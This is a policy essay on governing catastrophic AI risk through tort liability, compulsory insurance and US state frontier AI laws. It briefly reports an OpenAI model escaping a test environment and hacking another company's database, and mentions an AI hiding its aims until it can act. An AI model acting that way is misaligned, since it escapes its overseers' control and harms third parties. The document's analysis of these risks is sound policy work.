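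Weil replies that punitive damages exist partly because compensation alone deters too little, and that some precedents support high multiples. The best known is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensation, and several justices considered how much harm the defendant's scheme might have done. Weil also told AXRP that a statute could give companies fair warning of such awards, which might address the Court's due process concern.

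Fair warning may not be enough, because the Court held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. Almost everyone whose death counts towards N is outside the lawsuit. Weil could answer that the award charges the company for a risk it took rather than punishing it for injuring strangers, but no court has accepted that reasoning for a catastrophe that never occurred.

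Weil doubts that courts will make the change on their own and looks to legislatures to do it, although laws that reform tort liability almost always reduce it. Weil hopes that if AI causes alarm in the future, liability will seem moderate compared with a ban.

### Warning shots

Weil accepts the objection that if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, there is no earlier lawsuit in which a jury could award punitive damages. The threat of these damages can deter developers who have never had an accident, but only if they expect that a dangerous system would probably cause a smaller accident before a catastrophe. An AI system capable enough to hide its aims until it can act on them might not cause a smaller accident first.

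There has been at least one apparent warning shot. Ramakrishnan reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's online database. The incident closely resembles the escaped worm that he and his co-authors had imagined two years earlier, and it suggests that loss of control can produce limited accidents before a disaster. It provides much less evidence about biological weapons, where the first successful misuse could kill a great many people.

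A developer might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the large risk, for example by training a model to avoid customer complaints. A commenter on Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) raised a similar worry. Weil agreed that it was a potential problem and pointed to the elasticity terms, which direct the largest awards to accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. Reducing the small harms alone would not lower the total punitive damages. But a developer that eliminated every small harm would face no lawsuits and pay nothing, whatever the value of N.

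### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil suggests that expert witnesses estimate N by listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of it, the chance that it would do it if capable, and the harm, then multiply the three together. The sum would be a minimum, because it leaves out anything the experts failed to imagine. To be fair to the developer, the experts would have to judge the risk as it looked before the accident.

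Experts disagree widely about these probabilities, and raising the chance of extinction from one in a million to one in ten thousand raises N from $80 billion to $8 trillion. Weil answers that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. That works only for awards the company can afford. Suppose the correct N is $20 billion, and half of juries would set it at zero and half at $40 billion. The average is correct, but a company with $30 billion in assets can pay only $30 billion of the larger award, so it expects to pay $15 billion. Widely varying estimates therefore weaken deterrence even when they are right on average.

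Weil is only partly right to argue that regulators must estimate the same risk earlier, before an accident has revealed anything about the system. To justify requiring a $50 million precaution, a regulator needs to know only that it prevents more than $50 million of expected harm. But a punitive award rises in proportion to the estimate, so a tenfold error in the estimate produces a tenfold error in the award.

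A developer that thinks its model is safe will not worry much about liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most willing to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. To address this, Weil proposes requiring developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer, which is more cautious, also has to judge the risk.

### Foreign developers, governments and safety research

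Lawsuits work only against defendants a court can reach. If American liability became expensive, developers might move to countries with weaker rules. They could still be liable for injuries in the United States, but an American court can't easily collect from a company with no assets there. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. The most useful treaty would include China, but Weil admits that it may not be feasible.

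Lawsuits deter governments less than they deter companies. The law usually protects governments from being sued unless they consent, and taxpayers pay if they lose. Officials respond more to political pressure than to damages. If the United States nationalised its frontier developers, liability would have little influence on the most dangerous decisions. Even if developers stay private, liability offers no remedy for a war or for a government that uses AI to hold on to power.

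Liability also does little to encourage safety research that rivals can use for free. Weil would support this research with prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy. He also concedes that some harms are caused too indirectly for courts to assign liability. For example, if one developer publishes a technique that helps a rival catch up, and the rival's progress makes a third company rush out an unsafe model, the victims can't realistically sue the first developer.

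### Should tort law be central?

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued in May 2024 that tort law should fill gaps until proper regulation arrives and then support it. Cases can take years or decades, most end in settlements that create no precedent, and a victim of bank fraud may never learn that the thief used AI. For harms that would cost more than a company's assets, they recommended safety requirements that apply before release.

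That August, Weil replied that liability should be the centrepiece because it deals directly with the externality. Regulators know less than developers and are likely to require some useless precautions and miss some good ones. A company that has to pay for its risks will adopt the established precautions anyway, and has a reason to look for better ones. Weil answered the complaint that courts are slow by saying that a legislature can set the rules before the first case.

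Both sides would combine lawsuits with some government action. Weil would allow direct regulation of open-weight models and government help against foreign hackers. Van der Merwe and colleagues want lawsuits to continue under regulation, because regulators can fall under the industry's influence and a mandatory standard gives developers no reason to exceed it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether regulators could choose good precautions for a technology that even its developers don't fully understand.

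Van der Merwe and colleagues also warned that fear of liability could discourage developers from looking for dangers, and Ramakrishnan now considers this a main reason why liability alone is not enough. A test that reveals a dangerous ability helps a company fix it, but gives a future plaintiff evidence that the company knew. Manufacturers of toxic substances have faced the same temptation not to investigate. Strict liability would help only partly, because proof that a company knew of a danger would still raise its punitive damages. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that failed to investigate or to hire independent evaluators, but doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the problem.

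In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were appearing and that the law urgently needed to require investigation and independent checks before release. For catastrophic risks, Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger than Weil's. The main point in Weil's favour is that developers know more than regulators, but this advantage shrinks if the threat of lawsuits makes developers prefer not to know about the risks.

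### The law in December 2026

The first large group of lawsuits concerns chatbots' effects on their users. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October. According to a Tech Policy Press report that month, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

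Some private plaintiffs have tried to prove specific acts of carelessness. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests into a week to release GPT-4o before a Google launch. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. A federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. Character.AI and Google settled that suit and four related ones in January 2026, so no appeals court will use them to clarify the law.

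Several bills in Congress would widen liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under rules borrowed from product liability. The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act of 2026 would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, which a federal agency would enforce. That duty would not cover third parties such as the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would cover unintended harm to third parties. Congress has passed none of the three. California has already barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and has let people injured by companion chatbots sue.

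OpenAI, meanwhile, backed a bill in Illinois to limit developers' liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues oppose such broad protection, and caution that even protecting only developers who follow set rules would reduce the incentive to do more than the rules require. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system had injured them, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules, adopted in 2024, do cover software.

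Lawsuits have probably helped change how developers treat vulnerable users. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within weeks of the Raine family's suit in August 2025. In October, Character.AI, which was facing several suits, announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Legislators and regulators were also pressing both companies at the time, so the changes can't be attributed to the suits alone.

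The evidence is much weaker for catastrophic risks. Ramakrishnan suggests that fear of liability may be part of why developers take some severe risks seriously, and mentions that Anthropic delayed the public release of a model because of its hacking ability. But Anthropic had other reasons to delay, including the damage the model could do and the effect on the company's reputation. Nobody has shown that a frontier developer ran an extra test for biological weapons, or held back a model, because it feared a lawsuit.

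### What the case for lawsuits assumes

Victims must connect their injury to a particular model and developer. They often can when there is a record of a chatbot conversation. But a hospital hit by a cyberattack may never discover which model the attacker used, and if it was an open-weight model, the developer may have no record of its use.

The company must also be able to pay, which is true in the chatbot suits but not for the disasters that matter most here. Weil's formula would extend deterrence to some of those disasters, but current law does not permit the awards it requires. The formula also works only if smaller accidents come first, which seems more plausible for loss of control than for biological weapons.

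Finally, developers have to expect liability soon enough for it to affect what they build. A statute could create that expectation before any trial, but Congress has not passed one. A developer planning a release for next spring knows it could be liable for negligence, but it doesn't know whether its state's courts will treat the model as a product or hold the developer liable for a criminal's misuse of it. The developer may have released several models more capable than this one before an appeals court decides these questions.

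## Would compulsory insurance reduce catastrophic risk?

Compulsory insurance would allow a company to develop or release advanced models only if it held a policy that would pay victims up to a set limit. Every US state except New Hampshire has such a rule for drivers. One attraction is that the developer would pay a premium every year, whereas a lawsuit makes it pay years after an accident, if at all. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to require AI companies to carry insurance, with nuclear power as the model, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS.

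Supporters of compulsory insurance expect it to help prevent disasters as well as compensate victims, because an insurer with its own money at stake has a reason to make developers careful. But insurance can also make the people it covers less cautious.

### Prevention and moral hazard

Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps whatever it does not pay out in claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists the ways insurers try to reduce those claims. They charge risky customers more, make customers pay the first part of any loss, inspect premises, and refuse cover to anyone who ignores a safety standard. Some also pay for research. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal government did, and later lobbied to make airbags compulsory. In one US study, drivers who let an insurer monitor them for a possible discount were already safer than average and became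 30 percent safer.

An insurer may also have a reason to pay for safety that no single customer has. A fireproof roof protects the neighbours as well as the owner, so a company that insures most of the street gets much more of the benefit than the owner does. AI safety research is similar because rivals can use it for free.

Insurance can also increase risk through moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Economists have found strong evidence of it among insured drivers. A developer whose insurer would pay the first $2 billion of damages stands to lose up to $2 billion less in an accident, so some of the insurer's inspections only make up for carelessness that the policy caused. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, calls it a net regulatory effect when the insurer's prevention outweighs the moral hazard.

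Trout has a commercial interest in the answer because his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), sells insurance for AI systems. He says he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not pay for it.

### When prevention wins

Insurers can improve a company's incentives only if those incentives are poor to begin with. Trout therefore starts with why companies take too little care. Frontier developers do so because, among other reasons, they are racing each other, they share the benefits of safety research with competitors, and they share a reputation with the rest of the industry. Young companies run by optimistic founders also tend to ignore disasters that have never happened. An insurer, by contrast, is outside the race and has to hold capital against rare losses.

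The textbook reason for compulsory insurance is a different one: through a premium that follows the risk, a judgment-proof company pays in advance for damage it could never afford afterwards. For the largest developers, however, Trout expects this to help little, and the example from the last section points the same way. There, a $50 million precaution that cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points was worth only $30 million to a company with $30 billion in assets. Suppose that company now has to carry a $2 billion policy, and the insurer lowers the premium by exactly the fall in expected claims:

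0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million

The disaster would still bankrupt the company, so the precaution is now worth $32 million to it, and the company still declines it. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. A policy of that size would add $20 million to the precaution's value instead of $2 million, and the company would just break even. An insurer with a $2 billion limit would also save only $2 million in expected payouts from the precaution, so it has little financial reason to insist on it.

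The second question is whether insurers would try to prevent accidents. Trout finds that they try hardest when a few large customers each hold a big policy, because a careful inspection then costs little compared with the possible claim. Specialist insurers do better than general ones. Mutuals, which are owned by their customers, have the best record because members share the savings from fewer accidents and can put pressure on one another. Competition between insurers weakens prevention, because if one pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price the following year.

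Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance seems to have had a weak benefit or made matters worse for small, frequent pollution, but to have reduced harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks. This is the most relevant evidence Trout has for catastrophes, although a storage tank is much easier to inspect than a frontier model.

### Two mandates

Trout uses these findings to compare a mandate he considers nearly useless with one he recommends.

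| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that build on their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for failures of critical infrastructure, or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
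| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a company's own | Only financially strong insurers that do not belong to the developer |

The broad version would be easy to satisfy. Several insurers would compete for the business, sell limited policies cheaply, and learn about the risk from claims as they came in. Trout is almost certain that they would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest companies would use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, instead of buying cover. Google and Microsoft already have captives for other risks. A captive moves the loss from one part of a company to another, and its staff are unlikely to tell the parent to postpone a release.

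In the narrow version, the first claim might cost an insurer $2 billion, so it could not wait for claims before working out how a model could cause a disaster. Trout expects insurers to hire specialists for this. He also proposes that the law require a regular search for new threats. Insurers have coped fairly well with dangers they knew about but could not measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic surprised them.

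Barring captives is probably the most important of these differences. Without that rule, the companies with the most dangerous models would be most able to avoid an outside check.

### What the cover would cost

From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost a frontier developer 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit each year. For $300 million of cover, the premium would be

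0.06 × $300 million = $18 million

at the bottom of the range and $30 million at the top. Ordinary cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, or $150,000 to $1.5 million for the same amount of cover. So the AI policy would cost at least twelve times as much, and possibly two hundred times.

An insurer charging 6 to 10 percent would break even, before its own costs, if it paid out in full once every 10 to 17 years. Few people think a named catastrophe is that likely. Much of the price would reflect the insurer's ignorance, so safety work is worth more than the $2 million calculated above. If a $50 million precaution convinced the insurer to cut its rate from 10 to 7 percent on a $2 billion policy, the developer would save $60 million in one year. Developers would therefore have a strong incentive to impress underwriters, the people who decide whether to insure a risk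 and at what price. This would reduce risk only if underwriters could tell whether a model was actually safer or just presented better.

Trout expects the market to fail well before $2 billion, with insurers refusing to sell coverage much above $500 million. A mandate alone would then amount to a ban on frontier development. Some advocates of a moratorium might welcome that, but Trout does not.

He suggests two ways to create the missing cover. The developers could form a mutual and insure one another. If they refused, the government could compel insurers to share the risk through a joint underwriting association, a pool that regulators set up when nobody will sell a necessary kind of insurance. Premiums would be higher in the pool, so the threat of being placed in it might persuade developers to form the mutual.

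### The nuclear precedent

American electricity companies were at first unwilling to build nuclear reactors because they could not get affordable insurance. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which made insurance compulsory and placed liability for accidents on the plant's operator. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the three layers of the current system. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the operators jointly cover about $13 billion more, and the government provides a backstop. AIUC led the report, but its 37 authors include insurers, academics and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and not every author endorses every claim.

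The private layer comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool with a monopoly on this cover. Without that monopoly, dozens of competing insurers could have undercut it. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants, and charges higher premiums to plants that its inspectors rate poorly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that these ratings correlate with the findings of federal regulators. Operators also own a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It works with the industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and gives discounts to plants that do well.

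Insurers also judged the risk better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while the latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. For a fleet of a hundred reactors, the insurers' figure implies one accident every four years, and the government's implies one every two centuries. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

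Serious incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than a factor of ten. Insurers probably contributed, but nobody has separated their effect from that of federal inspectors, who could close a plant. Private insurers also cover only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. Even after decades of good results, American Nuclear Insurers offers little more cover, adjusted for inflation, than in 1957.

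CSIS doubts that the system would transfer easily to AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, under one regulator. An accident at one plant is a single local event, whereas a fault in a popular model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. The objection is strongest against insuring everyone who uses AI. Trout's narrow mandate would cover only a handful of developers, which are as easy to identify as nuclear operators.

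Speed is a more serious difference. Trout, Koyejo and their co-authors estimate that building a system, using it and learning from the results takes about fifty years for a nuclear plant and eight months for an AI agent. They see this as an advantage, because insurers could learn faster. But an inspector's report on a model may also be out of date before the policy comes up for renewal.

### What happened in cyber insurance

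Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, and closer to AI in its technology and customers. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) recounts how it developed. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. Victims began to sue, and insurers began to sell policies to pay for the lawsuits. By 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would improve computer security as they had improved fire safety, by finding out which defences worked and rewarding customers who used them.

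Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this mostly did not happen. Insurers lacked data, because companies hid any attack they did not have to report, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers did not foresee the sharp rise in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response.

Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, and still have old accounts without it. An insurer that demanded a technical inspection risked losing the customer to a competitor that did not. So insurers generally set premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that spent more on security saved little or nothing on insurance.

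The worst problem was how insurers handled investigations after an attack. A liability insurer can reduce its losses by preventing harm or by making it harder for victims to win in court. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers brought in lawyers early to keep an investigation's findings out of later lawsuits. Sometimes those lawyers did not want anyone to record which defences had been in place. As a result, the insurers' own claims files often did not show which precautions worked.

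Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because experts disagree about which safeguards make a model safe and few insurers employ anyone who could check. They conclude that governments should require reports, audits and tests directly. They admit that regulators would face many of the same difficulties, but regulators, unlike insurers, don't risk losing customers by asking probing questions.

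### Trout's reply

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts much of this history but replies that cyber insurers have started to improve. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form, and they have largely agreed on some minimum defences, including multi-factor authentication. An insurer can refuse cover to a company that lacks an obvious safeguard without measuring the risk exactly. AI insurers could start with these practices, since they can attack a model in a test at little cost, which nobody could do to a working reactor.

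Trout also points out that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017 two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32 percent of the premiums they collected that year. The policies were profitable partly because they excluded many catastrophes. The profits show that insurers charged enough overall, but not that they made anyone safer.

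He also argues that even crude premiums could help. If an insurer charges only by the size of a developer's operations, the developer isn't rewarded for being careful, but it does pay more as it expands. The AI race probably pushes companies to release models too quickly and too widely, so a charge on activity could slow them down.

Premiums would have to be large to change what developers do. If five developers each paid 10 percent a year on a $2 billion policy, their premiums would total $1 billion a year. Trout, Koyejo and their co-authors cite a projection that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, so the premiums would equal a quarter of one percent of that spending. No company would drop out of a race over that. To reduce catastrophic risk, compulsory insurance would have to work through inspections and conditions of cover, which cyber insurers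 handled badly and nuclear insurers seem to have handled well.

The narrow mandate copies the features of the nuclear arrangement that probably made it effective. A single insurer with a few large customers can inspect them thoroughly without fear that they will leave. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence comes from a competitive market with thousands of customers, so it counts more heavily against the broad mandate than against the narrow one. But a mutual would belong to the developers, who compete much more directly than its design assumes. They might agree to inspect one another strictly or to leave one another alone.

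### The market in 2026

Insurers have so far moved away from covering AI. Most business policies were written before generative AI became common, and they don't mention it or include it in their pricing. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, and that regulators have approved over 80 percent of requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover just because a plaintiff's complaint mentioned AI. Some insurers only want the option to exclude AI. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

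A few specialists are moving in the other direction. The reinsurer Munich Re pays if an insured AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla AI covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. AIUC insures only systems that have passed an audit against its own safety standard, and it requires new tests every quarter. This is close to what Trout says insurers should do. However, these policies mainly protect businesses that use AI agents, and AIUC's largest policy would provide 2.5 percent of the cover that the narrow mandate requires.

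Frontier developers have too little insurance even for ordinary lawsuits. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and is paying it from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers, as Trout predicted large developers would if nobody stopped them.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey don't see this as a crisis. They argued in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a specialised market will grow, as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature. CSIS has a reason to stress the problem, since its sponsor, Fathom, promotes licensed private inspectors as part of the solution. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about harms such as chatbots inventing refund policies, but their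 argument is less reassuring about catastrophes, which cyber insurers still tend to exclude.

For those, Trout and colleagues propose an industry mutual backed by other money, which could come partly from catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds earn a high rate of interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The bonds would bring in far more capital than insurers have, and some economists hope that their price would show how likely investors think a disaster is. Trout and colleagues are doubtful. Investors know much less about the models than developers do, so somebody would still have to assess the danger first. The bonds are also expensive, because investors must put up the full amount in advance. They currently provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover.

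Trout and colleagues think private insurers could offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and almost none for anything larger. Only a government could pay for a $100 billion disaster. They propose that the government charge developers for this guarantee or require security measures in return, because a free guarantee would itself create moral hazard.

### Why insurance needs liability

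Liability insurance pays what the customer owes to other people. If a developer is not legally liable for a disaster, its insurer owes nothing and has no reason to inspect the developer's models. A draft of California's frontier AI report implied that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they impose on others. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on that draft, objected for this reason that insurance probably would not work without liability.

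Partial liability weakens insurance in proportion. Take a $2 billion policy and a 0.3 percent chance of a disaster that would use up all of it. If the developer is certain to be liable, the insurer expects to pay

0.003 × $2 billion = $6 million

If victims would win only one case in five, the insurer expects to pay $1.2 million. Prevention is then worth a fifth as much to the insurer as it would be if victims always won, and hiring good lawyers is worth more.

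The type of liability matters too. Because courts judge negligence largely by industry practice, an insurer that covers the whole industry could keep its costs down by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout, who proposes a single insurer for all frontier developers, recognises this danger. He therefore prefers strict liability for the named catastrophes, which leaves less to dispute in court. The history of American workplace injuries offers some support for strict liability. After states made employers liable for injuries at work regardless of fault in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery also improved in those years, so insurers cannot be credited with the whole reduction.

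Strict liability can make customers pay twice for the same insurance, a drawback its supporters often overlook. Mark Geistfeld, in a paper whose abstract LexBlog published, points out that many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If developers must insure the same injuries, customers pay again through higher prices. This is a good reason not to extend strict liability to every minor AI accident, but it matters less for a catastrophe, where most of the damage would exceed what victims' own policies cover.

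### What the case for compulsory insurance assumes

Compulsory insurance can reduce catastrophic risk only if developers are legally responsible for the disasters in question. They are currently responsible for some accidents, but it is uncertain whether they are responsible for crimes committed with their models, and war between states falls outside the scheme. The narrow mandate would require cover for biological attacks, but insurers have always been poor at controlling deliberate crime. Cyber insurers may even have encouraged it by paying ransoms.

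Compulsory insurance also requires somebody willing to sell the cover. Nobody sells $2 billion of it today, so the developers would have to form a mutual or a government would have to force insurers to take part. Trout and colleagues believe policies worth billions could be available for AI agents by 2030, but only if insurers share data and agree on standards, and they expect frontier developers' worst risks to need separate arrangements even then.

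The insurer must then be able to recognise a dangerous model, which is the weakest assumption for now. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and the broker Gallagher Re found, in an analysis cited by CSIS, that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, as happens in the nuclear industry, and reporting laws could supply some of the missing data. But even a developer's own engineers may not know what a new model can do, and the insurer would have to decide whether to cover it before the next one was released.

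## Can US states regulate the most advanced AI on their own?

Customers, courts and insurers need to know how dangerous a model is, and its developer has little reason to tell them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027.

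Supporters expect these laws to change practice across the country. A developer sells the same model in every state, so it will probably follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. As DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out, a document that one state forces a company to publish is available to everyone. These documents should expose weak safeguards, which regulators, customers or plaintiffs can press the company to improve. Supporters also expect Congress to copy what has worked. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar. The Daily Herald described the bill as part of a push for a "state-driven national framework".

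### How the bills became milder

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced the first of these bills, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations) and more than $100 million to train. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI, says the bill would have required developers to have a way to shut a model down completely. Companies that rented out computing power would also have had to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even keen European supporters of AI safety would have found these requirements too burdensome.

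Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. The next bill, Wiener's SB 53, supports that explanation. It kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing companies, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

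SB 53 had itself become milder on its way through the legislature. Lawmakers added a requirement for outside audits in July 2025 and later removed it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar history. Early versions required outside audits, protected whistleblowers and banned the release of models that posed too high a risk, but all three provisions have been removed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties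 by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, generally follows the stricter version where California's and New York's laws differ. It also adds a yearly independent audit that neither of the other states requires.

### What the three laws require

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* share most of their wording.

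| | California (SB 53) | New York (amended RAISE Act) | Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new covered model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
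| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same case |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |
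| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits |

All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve an AI model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

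The most important change is that a large developer now breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own safety framework. But the developer still writes the framework, and it can weaken a promise if it publishes and explains the new version. Most of the changes Zhu traced weakened promises.

State officials also learn about models that the public never sees. A large developer must send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks it finds in its internal use of its models. No customer or insurer could demand this information about a model that is not for sale. California lets the developer choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, but New York must approve any change.

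No state can use these laws to stop a dangerous release. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement only has to cover details such as owners, addresses and contacts. CSIS points to Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public. No authority could have forced the company to withhold it, and a competitor might have decided differently.

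The Illinois audit is stronger than anything in the other two laws, but it has limits. The auditor checks whether the developer follows its framework and the act's other publication rules, so a developer with weak promises could pass. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may remove trade secrets and security information before giving the report to the state. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version.

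### What a violation would cost

The company in the earlier example could promise the $50 million precaution in its framework and then quietly leave it out. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so the company would still be $49 million ahead if it were caught and fined. An attorney general could count several violations, but it would take 50 at the maximum penalty to cancel the saving in California, or 18 in New York or Illinois.

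The smallest company subject to the full rules has a yearly revenue of just over $500 million, so a $3 million fine would cost it about 0.6 percent of one year's revenue. Most of the relevant companies are far larger. If technology companies spend $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure, as projected in the last section, the industry spends $3 million about every four minutes. A company responsible for a tenth of that spending would spend $3 million in about forty minutes.

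A developer that breaks these laws may face lawsuits as well as a fine. None of the laws lets members of the public sue over a broken framework or a missing report, although California lets safety staff sue a developer that breaks the whistleblower rules. But the laws leave other legal duties in place, so an injured person could use a developer's failure to follow its framework as evidence of negligence, much like a failure to follow industry practice. The laws may therefore deter more by creating evidence for lawsuits than through their own penalties, at least for harms a company can afford to pay for.

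Penalties that grow with time would be harder to ignore. A federal draft from June 2026 proposed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). At the maximum rate, a company that skipped the $50 million precaution would lose its savings after 50 days, and a year-long violation could cost it $365 million.

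### Do the laws still cover the best models?

All three laws use training compute as a rough measure of danger. A developer can often estimate it before training begins, and few small companies can afford 10^26 operations. The measure works as long as the most capable models also take the most compute to train.

It is no longer safe to assume that the most advanced models take more than 10^26 operations to train. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than that, including some that advanced the frontier. CSIS reports that in May the research group Epoch AI estimated that only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 had exceeded 10^26. All three date from 2025, and newer models have overtaken them. About fifteen others were between 10^25 and 10^26.

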